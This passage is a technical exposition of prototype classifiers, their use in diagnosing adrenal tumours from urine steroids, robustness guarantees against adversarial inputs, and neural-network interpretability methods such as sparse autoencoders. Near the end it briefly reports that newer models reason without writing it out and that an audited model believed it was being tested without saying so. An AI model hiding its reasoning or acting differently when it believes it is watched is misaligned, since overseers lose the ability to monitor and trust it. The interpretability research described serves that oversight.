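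Training doesn't remove the ambiguity, because each update changes $\Omega$ only along directions in which items differ from prototypes. If $\Omega$ starts as the identity matrix, as is common, the part of it that doesn't affect the distance between any item and any prototype changes only through the overall rescaling. Suppose the duplicated measurement is useless for the classification. Training can shrink its effect on the distance to zero and still leave two equal diagonal entries, cancelled by negative entries off the diagonal. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run would start with the same values in the part that training doesn't correct.

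The simplest correction removes this leftover after training by replacing $\Omega$ with $\Omega P$, where $P$ projects onto the directions in which the data vary. Among all the matrices that give the same distances, $\Omega P$ has the smallest entries. For the duplicated measurement, it gives the second row of the table. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the analyst also drops directions with very little variance, which changes the distances slightly and requires choosing a cut-off.

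The projection divides the relevance equally between the copies, which may suggest that the classifier needs both. Another correction therefore reports the smallest relevance that each feature could have without changing the distances. For each copy this is zero, because the other copy can replace it. If a feature's smallest possible relevance is well above zero, no other features can replace it. A researcher who wants to drop expensive measurements needs this second correction.

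### Adrenal tumours

The adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, produce steroid hormones. Scans done for other reasons often reveal a tumour on one of them. Most of these tumours are harmless adenomas, but a few are carcinomas, which doctors can cure only with early surgery. Size is a poor guide to whether a tumour is malignant. In one earlier study, a 4 cm cut-off detected 81% of the malignant tumours but correctly cleared only 61% of the benign ones.

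Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011), in *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, tried to tell adenomas from carcinomas using urine. They measured 32 steroids in 24-hour samples from 102 patients with adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. They took the logarithm of each value and expressed it relative to values from 88 healthy people, so all 32 features had comparable scales. They then trained matrix relevance LVQ 1,000 times, each time on a random 90% of the patients, and tested it on the other 10%.

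With all 32 steroids, the classifier detected 90% of the carcinomas and correctly classified 90% of the adenomas. With the nine most relevant steroids, both figures were 88%. The limit was nine because a faster type of instrument could measure only about ten steroids at a time.

The three steroids with the highest relevances were tetrahydro-11-deoxycortisol (THS), pregnenetriol and pregnenediol. THS is a breakdown product of 11-deoxycortisol, which an enzyme normally converts into the hormone cortisol. The other two come from early stages in the production of male sex hormones. Their high relevances make biological sense because carcinoma cells seem to lose some of the enzymes for the later steps, so unfinished products build up and leave the body in the urine.

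Steroids from the same production line are likely to be correlated, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution. Averaging over 1,000 runs shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few patients, but the same ambiguity in $\Lambda$ could affect every run. Two other results are more convincing. Arlt and colleagues gave the selected steroids to two standard statistical methods. One of them, logistic regression, had failed on all 32 steroids but did almost as well as LVQ with the short lists. *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* (2022) also lists a study of different patients by Kerkhofs and colleagues (2015), in which THS was again the most informative steroid. A single cut-off on THS detected all 27 carcinomas and correctly ruled out carcinoma in 99% of the patients without it. If that result held elsewhere, doctors could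 use the cut-off without prototypes or a relevance matrix.

In the first study, 36 of the 45 patients with carcinomas already had metastases, and *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* (2021) objects that such cases pose no real diagnostic challenge. Arlt and colleagues found no effect of metastasis or tumour size on the steroid patterns, but with only nine carcinomas that had not spread, they could easily have missed an effect.

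The later EURINE-ACT study avoided this problem by recruiting people with newly discovered tumours, whether or not the tumours looked suspicious. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) report results from 14 centres in 11 countries in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. They trained the classifier on 139 earlier patients, then used its distances to sort the new participants into low, moderate and high risk.

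| | Arlt and colleagues | Bancos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 147 | 2,017 |
| Carcinomas | 45 (31%) | 98 (4.9%) |
| Steroids | 32 | 15 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Carcinomas detected | 90% | 85% (high risk) |
| Other tumours wrongly flagged | 10% | 8% (high risk) |

The accuracy held up well, but only 83 of the 240 people in the high-risk group (35%) had a carcinoma. Bancos and colleagues had set the threshold to give more than 65%. Much of the shortfall is probably because carcinomas were rarer among the people tested here than among the training patients, 29% of whom had one. With that proportion, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a high-risk group in which about 81% had a carcinoma.

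The test is more useful in combination with others.

| Criteria for suspecting a carcinoma | People flagged | Carcinomas among them |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour of at least 4 cm | 488 | 96 (20%) |
| High steroid risk | 240 | 83 (35%) |
| At least 4 cm and a suspicious scan | 247 | 95 (38%) |
| All three | 106 | 81 (76%) |

Adding the steroid test to tumour size and scan results removed 127 of 152 false alarms. It also removed 14 carcinomas from the flagged group, but 12 of these fell into a moderate-risk group of 70 people, for whom Bancos and colleagues suggest individual review. Fewer false alarms could spare people surgery, since 245 of the 563 people who had their tumour removed did not need the operation.

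Clinicians could use such a test, but the study doesn't show that it improves their decisions, because the centres never saw the steroid results. They also wouldn't need to read a prototype, since the output is a risk category. Interpretability was useful earlier, when researchers used the relevances to choose a short list of steroids and compared it with what they knew about the disease.

The study also showed a limit of explaining by the closest prototype. An item can be closer to the adenoma prototype than to the carcinoma prototype without being an adenoma. Another 65 people had other malignant tumours, such as cancers that had spread from elsewhere. The classifier had prototypes only for adenomas and adrenal carcinomas, and it put 30 of these people in the low-risk group.

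### How much change can a classification withstand?

For a single decision, the distances also give a guarantee. Let $a$ be the distance from an item to its closest prototype and $b$ the distance to the closest prototype of another class. Now change the item by some amount $\varepsilon$, measured with the same distance. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The changed item is therefore at most $a+\varepsilon$ from its original prototype and at least $b-\varepsilon$ from every prototype of another class. The class can't change as long as $a+\varepsilon<b-\varepsilon$, which means

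$$\varepsilon<\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

Suppose the k-means prototypes A, B and C had the labels setosa, versicolor and virginica. Flower 1 is 0.14 cm from A and 3.42 cm from B. Half the gap between these distances is 1.64 cm, and no change smaller than that can alter the flower's class. Flower 51 is almost as close to C as to B, so its guarantee is only 0.012 cm. The formula needs ordinary distances because the triangle inequality doesn't hold for squared ones. Many LVQ programs use squared distances, and half the gap between those would give flower 1 a false guarantee of 5.8.

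Researchers use this margin to protect classifiers against *adversarial attacks*, small changes to an input chosen to cause a mistake. Saralajew and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for a broad family of distances and tested it on handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they allowed changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance, enough to change all 784 pixels by about 0.056 each or to turn two black pixels white. The table compares two prototype classifiers with two neural networks trained for robustness.

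| Classifier | Errors on unchanged digits | Upper limit on errors under attack | Network or prototype evaluations per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized LVQ, 256 prototypes per class | 4.2% | 65.6% | 1 |
| LVQ with flat sheets of prototypes | 2.9% | 55.3% | 1 |
| Network with a geometric guarantee | 11.9% | 55.5% | At least 749 |
| Network trained and tested with random noise | 1.1% | 31.0% | 100 |

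The noise-based network is clearly better on both kinds of error, but its guarantee is statistical and requires evaluating the network many times. Once the classifier has computed the distances to its prototypes, the prototype guarantee takes one subtraction and a division by two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, generalized LVQ misclassified 51% of the unchanged images, so its robustness there has little practical value.

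The limit of 65.6% turned out to be far too pessimistic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, calculated the exact effect of the worst possible attack. The same classifier stays correct on 67.1% of the digits, not just the 34.4% that the half-gap guarantees. The reason is visible with two prototypes that are a distance $D$ apart. Under Euclidean distance, the item's distance from the boundary is exactly

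$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D}=\frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{D}.$$

The last factor is always at least 1, and it is large when the item is far from both prototypes, as images usually are. For flower 51, it raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.017 cm. In another classifier that Voráček and Hein trained on the digits, the half-gap averaged 0.39 and the exact margin 1.99. Under attack, that classifier stayed correct on 73.0% of the digits, compared with 62.8% for the best network in their comparison that had a non-statistical guarantee. The classifier has 4,000 prototypes, so a person could check individual decisions but would be unlikely to read the whole model.

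Storing prototypes isn't enough to make a classifier robust. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a probabilistic version of LVQ with a different cost function. It misclassified only 1.7% of unchanged digits, but attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 made it misclassify every digit. Under the same attacks, generalized LVQ had error rates between 16% and 21%. Generalized LVQ's cost function rewards a large gap between $d^-$ and $d^+$, and the guarantee depends on that gap.

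Users can also use the margin to identify doubtful decisions. If the classifier refuses every digit with a margin below 0.3, no attack of that size can change a digit's class without being refused, but the classifier also refuses about 20% of ordinary digits. Most of the refused 9s were close to a prototype of a 4, so the prototypes also explain the refusal. But a large margin doesn't prove that the answer is right, because a misclassified item can also be far from the boundary.

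With a learned relevance matrix, the guarantee applies to the learned distance, $\sqrt{\delta}$. A change of a given size uses up more of the margin when the feature has high relevance, and may use up none when the feature is irrelevant. Saralajew and colleagues warn that such a classifier can look fragile in standard tests, which measure changes with the ordinary distance. For a steroid profile, it would be more useful to know how far each hormone can shift before the diagnosis changes, which the linear formula for the evidence gives directly for any two prototypes.

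## How do the internal representations of supervised networks differ?

The simplest prototype classifier does the same calculation as the simplest neural network. Suppose there are two classes with one prototype each, $b$ and $c$. The earlier comparison of squared distances puts an item $x$ in the class of $b$ if

$$\lVert x-c\rVert^2-\lVert x-b\rVert^2=2\,(b-c)\cdot x-\big(\lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2\big)$$

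is positive. The right side multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and subtracts a constant. A single network unit does the same, and its weights here are twice the difference between the prototypes.

Taking the difference between prototypes loses information. For example, the prototypes (1, 3) and (3, 1) have the same difference as (11, 13) and (13, 11), even though every number in the second pair is 10 higher.

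| $b$ | $c$ | Weights | Constant | Squared distances from (2, 5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (−4, 4) | 0 | 5 and 17 | 12 |
| (11, 13) | (13, 11) | (−4, 4) | 0 | 145 and 157 | 12 |

In both rows, an item gets the class of $b$ whenever its second feature is larger than its first, so the two classifiers agree on every possible item. But if all the data lie between 0 and 4, (1, 3) may well be a typical item, while (11, 13) is far from all the data.

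The weights therefore show which difference matters to the classifier but not where the data lie. You can't tell from (−4, 4) whether the items have values around 2 or around 12. The example also shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier's prototypes resemble any of the items.

The generalized LVQ cost does distinguish the two pairs, because it divides by the sum of the distances. With squared distances, the item (2, 5) has a cost of −0.55 with the nearby prototypes and −0.04 with the distant ones, so the nearby pair has the lower cost. If the item's true class is that of $c$, both signs flip and the distant pair has the lower cost.

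We can also turn a linear classifier's weights into a pair of prototypes by starting at any point on the boundary between the classes and moving the same distance to either side, at right angles to the boundary. *Prototype Classification* (Graf, Bousquet and colleagues, 2009) expresses several kinds of linear classifier, including the support vector machine, through pairs of generalized prototypes. The logistic regression that nearly matched LVQ on the steroid data could be rewritten as two steroid profiles in the same way. But the analyst would have to choose where along the boundary to place them, and the regression gives no basis for that choice.

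### What the weights in a network refer to

A network's *hidden layers* are the layers between its input and its output. A unit in these layers is often called a neuron, and its output is called its *activation*. Most units apply a function called the *ReLU* to the weighted sum of their inputs. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight for each input feature, so its weights have the same format as an input. For a network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels, we can print each unit's 784 weights as a picture. But the picture shows a filter rather than an example input. If a unit has the weights (−1, 0, 1) for three neighbouring pixels, it measures how much brighter the right pixel is than the left.

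| Pixels | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) | 0.6 |

The vector (−1, 0, 1) makes sense as a filter, where the zero means that the middle pixel has no effect. As a prototype, it would be a strange image with negative brightness on the left and a black pixel in the middle, because a matching item should have values close to the prototype's.

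In deeper layers, the weights don't have the format of an input. A weight of 0.7 from unit 12 to unit 40 determines how strongly unit 12 affects unit 40, and we can't interpret it until we know what makes unit 12 active. That depends on unit 12's own weights, and so on back to the input.

The size of a weight isn't fixed either. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3. For the input (4, 3), its activation is 5 and it passes on 15. Now multiply the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The activation is 50, and the unit still passes on 50 × 0.3 = 15. This works for every input and every positive factor, because

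$$\max(0,\,a z)=a\,\max(0,\,z)\qquad\text{for } a>0.$$

If the unit adds a constant to its weighted sum, that constant must be multiplied by the same factor. The network's outputs don't change, so a unit with a large weight isn't necessarily important.

This rescaling doesn't change the ratios between a first-layer unit's incoming weights, so the filter above still compares right and left. In deeper layers, even the ratios can change, because each earlier unit can have its own scale. If we make unit 12 ten times as active and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its weight into unit 40 looks ten times less important relative to unit 40's other incoming weights. A prototype can't be rescaled this way. Multiplying an iris prototype by 10 would give it petals 15 or 50 cm long, and different flowers would be closest to it.

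### One winner or many features

A map assigns each item to one best-matching unit, a rule that Biehl and colleagues call winner-takes-all, so a map with $K$ prototypes has $K$ possible assignments. A supervised network's hidden layer can have many active units at once. If each of $k$ units is either on or off, the layer has up to $2^k$ states. Twenty such units have up to 1,048,576 states, slightly more than the number of prototypes in Kohonen's patent map.

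The difference matters most when an item combines properties that vary independently. A one-winner code needs eight prototypes to describe vehicles that are red or blue, cars or lorries, and facing left or right, whereas three on-off features are enough. With ten more such properties, the code would need 8,192 prototypes, compared with thirteen features. Features also take fewer examples to learn, because a network that learns to detect red can use the same feature for cars and lorries, while a prototype of a red lorry needs examples of red lorries.

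But a code with many active features is harder to read, because the reader has to know which features are active and how later layers combine them. A prototype model can summarise an item with one prototype. It can describe the item in more detail by reporting the distances to all $K$ prototypes instead of only the winner, but then the reader has $K$ numbers to interpret.

### More features than units

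In the vehicle example, every feature had its own unit, but a layer can also store more features than it has units, which is known as *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two units and each of three features adds a fixed pair of numbers to them: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from the same point, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the products and applies the ReLU.

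| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The code works perfectly when one feature is present, poorly with two and not at all with three. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together. But unit 1 changes with all three features, so a reader can't tell from its activation alone which one is present.

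Units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called *polysemantic*, and researchers have often treated them as signs of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose two features add (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to a layer of two units. Both units respond to both features because the features don't line up with individual units, but there are only as many features as units, and the next layer can recover both features exactly.

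Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic units are. The same post reports that GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked on that analysis at OpenAI, argued that better tools and more careful thought make most neurons readable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

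The argument begins with a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata noticed that cat faces and car fronts both have a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a later revision of the essay, according to which the neuron does detect cats and cars, and the V is their common feature.

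*I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the essay, in which Cammarata explains most mixed neurons by gradual growth. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the larger language model Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit found one main job for about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation), two related jobs for about 7%, and no explanation yet for 2–4%.

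The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress, as Mowshowitz points out, because the two figures measure different things. The older one counts neurons for which a short text predicts most of the variation, while the newer one counts neurons with one main function. They also come from different models, though the 70% figure for GPT-2 removes that difference. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Nanda also worries about completeness, since a neuron with an obvious main function may do something else in combination with others.

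If Cammarata is right, people can read many network units one at a time, as they do with prototypes, though from a different kind of evidence. An iris prototype's petal length is written in the model. To interpret a neuron, someone has to look at what activates it and guess what the examples share, and people can spend thousands of hours with InceptionV1 before anyone sees the V.

### Turning features into prototypes

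Backpropagation can also produce prototypes, even though it never averages the data. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) studies a family of models in which one number determines whether the stored weights look like features or prototypes.

They start from *associative memory*, a type of network that stores patterns and completes a partial or damaged one. It assigns an energy to every possible pattern of activity $\sigma$ and changes one unit at a time to lower it:

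$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F(\xi^{\mu}\cdot\sigma),\qquad F(z)=\max(0,z)^n.$$

Here $\xi^{\mu}$ is the $\mu$-th stored pattern, and its inner product with $\sigma$ measures how well the two match. John Hopfield's original 1982 memory corresponds to $n=2$ without the cut-off at zero. It can hold only a few patterns before they interfere with each other, because several moderate matches can outweigh one excellent match. Raising matches to a higher power reduces this interference. By Krotov and Hopfield's formula, a memory with 100 units can recall about 11 random patterns without errors for $n=2$, 360 for $n=3$ and 7,240 for $n=4$.

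"Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition" classifies handwritten digits with a model whose stored patterns each contain 784 pixel values and ten class values. The model receives an image and fills in the class. The paper shows that doing this in one step is almost exactly equivalent to running a network with one hidden layer. Each stored pattern corresponds to a hidden unit, with the pixel values as its incoming weights and the class values as its outgoing weights. The unit's activation is its match with the image, raised to the power $n-1$, where $n$ is the exponent in the model's energy function. Setting $n=2$ gives an ordinary ReLU network.

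Suppose one stored pattern matches an image perfectly, with a score of 1, and another scores 0.9. The activations below show how much the weaker match still counts.

| $n$ | Activation for a match of 1 | Activation for a match of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.05 |

When $n$ is small, many units contribute to each answer, so each can specialise in a part that several digits share. When $n$ is large, the best-matching unit determines the answer almost alone, so it has to contain everything needed to recognise the digit.

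Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on 60,000 digits, starting from random weights. For $n=2$ and $n=3$, the stored patterns don't look like digits, and most of them support between three and five different classes. For $n=20$, many are recognisable digits. A margin of weights near zero surrounds them, where the thickness of handwriting varies and a pixel can be on or off without affecting the result. For $n=30$, most show whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% support a single class. On over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other unit contributed less than 90% as much as the leading one.

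The change reduced accuracy only slightly. Networks with $n=2$ misclassified about 1.6% of the test digits, those with $n=3$ slightly fewer, and the error was still competitive around $n=20$. This is good evidence that a network's format depends on how it combines its units as well as on the data. But the digits are centred and easy to classify, so a whole-digit template works unusually well for them. Unlike averages of real digits, the templates can also take values outside the range of real digits of their class, and a few of the stored patterns at $n=30$ still resemble no digit.

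Whether a network learns features or prototypes depends on more than the power $n$. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) finds prototype behaviour at $n=2$, where Krotov and Hopfield found only features. It uses the classical memory, which is trained by adding up contributions from the stored patterns rather than by correcting classification errors, so the difference may come from the training. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) uses a dense memory as a classifier and calls its weights only "mildly interpretable". To interpret them, a reader has to combine what a hidden unit matches with how much it influences each class.

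### Sparse autoencoders

For large networks that already exist, researchers can't choose a steeper activation function and hope for prototypes. They have to find readable parts in the activations afterwards. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller model that tries to do this. It rewrites the activations $a$ of a layer as

$$a\approx d_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i\,d_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0,\ \text{with most } f_i=0.$$

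Each *direction* $d_i$ has one number for every unit in the layer, and its strength $f_i$ measures how much of it is present. There are usually many more directions than units. Training adjusts the directions and how the strengths are calculated so that the sum reproduces the activations with only a few strengths above zero. In the example with two units and three features, an autoencoder with three directions could learn the three arrows. It would then represent the confusing activations (−0.5, 0.87) as feature 2 alone.

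Vector quantization is the special case of this formula in which $d_0$ is zero, exactly one strength is 1, and the rest are 0. The directions are then prototypes, and each item is replaced by one of them. Sparse autoencoders allow several nonzero strengths, which makes the code much richer, but their directions can't be read directly because they are lists of activations. To interpret a direction, researchers look at the inputs for which its strength is high and try to name what those inputs have in common.

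InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at different angles, and earlier researchers had noticed gaps in the series. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The new curve detectors are more convincing than an isolated feature with a plausible name because the known series of angles gave the researchers something specific to look for.

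Plausible names alone are weak evidence. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations for untrained networks with random weights.

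An untrained network can have meaningful features because its inputs already contain structure, and a random layer can pass some of it on. A feature that responds to religious words might therefore reflect the text and reveal little about what the network learned. Running the same method on an untrained copy shows which features appear only in the trained network. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing explanations against such alternatives, and also ask whether the evidence can single out one explanation. When a measurement was duplicated, different relevance matrices all described the classifier exactly, so the evidence could not single out one of them.

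Another reason to doubt the features is that they can be unstable and vague. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature named "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. When researchers used the features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

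A more basic difficulty is that a network may not represent a feature along a straight line. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes a model that represents the position of a car in a simulation. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from those for one position to those for another, the output became garbled partway along, and on some lines the car jumped to an unrelated place. The activations for real positions seem to lie along a curve, so a point halfway between two of them can match no real position or match a third one. The empty iris unit is a similar case, but a reader can check its petal length of 2.9 cm against the flowers, which isn't possible with a list of activations. Networks that store prototypes in latent space have the same problem.

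### Translating activations into text

The laboratories that did much of this work have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components. A complete account has proven difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

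Part of the reason is urgency. People can monitor the reasoning that language models often write out, but Lindsey notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That makes a partial reading of the activations more useful than a complete one that comes too late.

*Natural language autoencoders* are one way to do the translation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the language model they want to read to turn an activation vector into a description, and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation vector. The reward depends on how close the reconstructed vector is to the original.

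The arrangement resembles a codebook in signal transmission, where the message is the number of a prototype. A sparse autoencoder would transmit a few directions and their strengths. Here the message is text, which anyone can read without first working out what a numbered entry stands for.

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activations, but not that a person will understand it as the second copy of the model does. Training could produce wording that lets the second copy reconstruct the activations but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, though they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention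 this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods, which supports the descriptions better than their fluency does.

The *Jacobian lens* is a more mechanical way to translate a layer's activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly, and the lens averages many such tables into one fixed rule for the translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by first sorting the activations into clusters, making a table for each and giving little weight to clusters that translate badly. The improved version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, so grouping similar vectors was useful even though nobody interpreted the groups themselves.

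### Mixtures of prototypes

Kohonen's method of describing an item by a few prototypes has nearly the same formula as a sparse autoencoder. For an item $x$ and prototypes $m_i$, it chooses the coefficients that make

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,$$

as small as possible. The prototypes come from a trained map and stay fixed. Suppose one prototype of news articles has 8 mentions of "profit" and none of "minister", and another has none of "profit" and 6 of "minister". An article with 4 and 3 mentions is at a distance of 5 from both, so neither is a good summary. Half of each reproduces the article exactly.

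The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so an article twice as long gets both prototypes in full. But they can't be negative, which keeps the description readable. Suppose the prototypes were (8, 2) and (6, 4) instead, and the article had 2 mentions of "profit" and 6 of "minister". If negative coefficients were allowed, the article would equal −1.4 times the first prototype plus 2.2 times the second, an exact fit that doesn't help a reader understand the article. Without negative coefficients, the best fit leaves an error of about 3.9, which correctly shows that the article can't be made by adding these prototypes together.

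Describing items as mixtures of prototypes gives a map some of the capacity of a distributed code. A map with 2,000 prototypes can describe an item with one of 2,000 single prototypes or one of 1,999,000 pairs, before counting different proportions. Each prototype in the mixture is still an average of real items in the original features. Kohonen reports that a mixture represents an item more accurately than the best-matching prototype does. However, the map still assigns the item by distance, so the mixture describes the item without explaining its assignment.

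*Archetypal* sparse autoencoders apply part of this idea to deep networks. They have to build each direction as a weighted average of the activations of real data points, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder can place its directions anywhere. Like a map's prototypes, these directions stay within the range of the data they average, which should make them less arbitrary. A reader can also look up the inputs with the largest coefficients. But because each direction is still an average of activations, people have to interpret it through the inputs that went into it, as with the relational maps that store only coefficients.

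### Maps of activations

A self-organizing map can also help people interpret a network without replacing any part of it. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) looks for the layers in which a network represents concepts such as "French painter". The network in the main example predicts from a painter's biography whether a major museum displays at least one of their paintings, and it was right 72.6% of the time on a balanced test set.

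d'Aquin passes the biographies through the network and records the activations of each of its three layers. A separate map of 15 by 15 units learns from each layer. The prototypes are mixtures of activations, so nobody tries to read them. Instead, d'Aquin counts how often each map unit is the best match for all painters, then repeats the count for French painters only. If the two patterns differ, the layer's activations contain information about being French.

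To put a number on the difference, d'Aquin tried several measures and preferred the *relative entropy*:

$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the concept's items at unit $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of all items there. It is zero if the two patterns are the same. If all items are spread evenly over four units but 70% of the French painters are at one of them and 10% at each of the others, it is 0.45.

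The maps for painters with and without work in museums looked similar in the early layers and clearly different in the last layer before the output. This is expected, since the last layer has to separate the two groups. d'Aquin also used this expectation to choose between the measures, so the match can't count as independent support for the chosen measure. French painters seemed to gather in one corner of the last layer's map, which might mean that the network uses nationality to help separate the two groups.

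Part of that pattern could be due to chance, because there were only 151 French painters for 225 map units. Any random group of 151 painters would also look patchy and have a relative entropy above zero. Comparing the French painters with many such groups would show how much of the difference is not due to chance. The gathering in a corner is also meaningful only if the map is well ordered, and d'Aquin trained it with the Mexican hat function, which gave Maruccia and colleagues badly disordered maps. The relative entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the units are on the grid.

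Even a clear difference would only show that nationality can be recovered from the activations. The network might not use it. Testing whether it does would mean changing the part of the activations that carries nationality and seeing whether the predictions change.

The table compares the formats by what a reader gets from each.

| | Prototypes, one winner | Mixture of prototypes | Hidden layer of a network | Sparse autoencoder |
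|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Same features and units of measurement as the data | Same, with a few coefficients per item | One weight per input feature in the first layer, one per earlier unit in deeper layers | One number per unit of the layer it describes |
| What one unit means | An average of similar items | One ingredient of an item | A filter that may respond to several things | A pattern of activations that people name from examples |
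| Exactness of explanation | Exact for the assignment | Known error for the item, but no explanation of the assignment | Exact as arithmetic, but usually too long to follow | Approximate, with possible errors in both the reconstruction and the names |
| Capacity | $K$ answers from $K$ prototypes | 1,999,000 pairs from 2,000 prototypes | Up to $2^k$ states from $k$ on-off units | More features than the layer has units, if few are active at once |

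## Can a deep network be given readable prototypes?

Prototypes made of raw pixels work badly on photographs, and generalized LVQ classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A trained network gives a better basis for comparison, since images of the same class tend to lie close together in its latent space. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) put one prototype per class into the latent space of a small network and classified 79% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

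But a prototype in that space is a list of 64 activations, which means nothing to a reader, so designers have to represent it with a picture. They can train a decoder to convert it into an image, or find a training image with the same or nearly the same activations.

### Drawing the prototype with a decoder

In 2018, Li and colleagues combined a prototype classifier with an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder network learns to compress an image into a short latent vector $z$ and a decoder network learns to restore the image from $z$. The prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_M$ have as many entries as $z$, so the decoder can turn them into images too.

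To classify an image, the model computes its squared distance to every prototype and adds up these distances with learned weights:

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j=1}^{M}W_{kj}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2.$$

The network assigns the image to the class $k$ with the highest score. If $W_{kj}$ is strongly negative, closeness to prototype $j$ counts in favour of class $k$.

Training lowers the classification error and the difference between each image and its restored version. It also lowers two terms that tie the prototypes to the data. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the 2018 design, writes them as

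$$R_1=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\lVert p_j-z_i\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\min_j\lVert z_i-p_j\rVert^2,$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_B$ are the latent vectors of a batch of training images. $R_2$ is the quantization error in latent space, with squared distances, and keeps every image near some prototype. $R_1$ keeps every prototype near some image. The pictures depend on $R_1$, because training fits the decoder only to the latent vectors of real images, and a vector far away from them could decode into anything.

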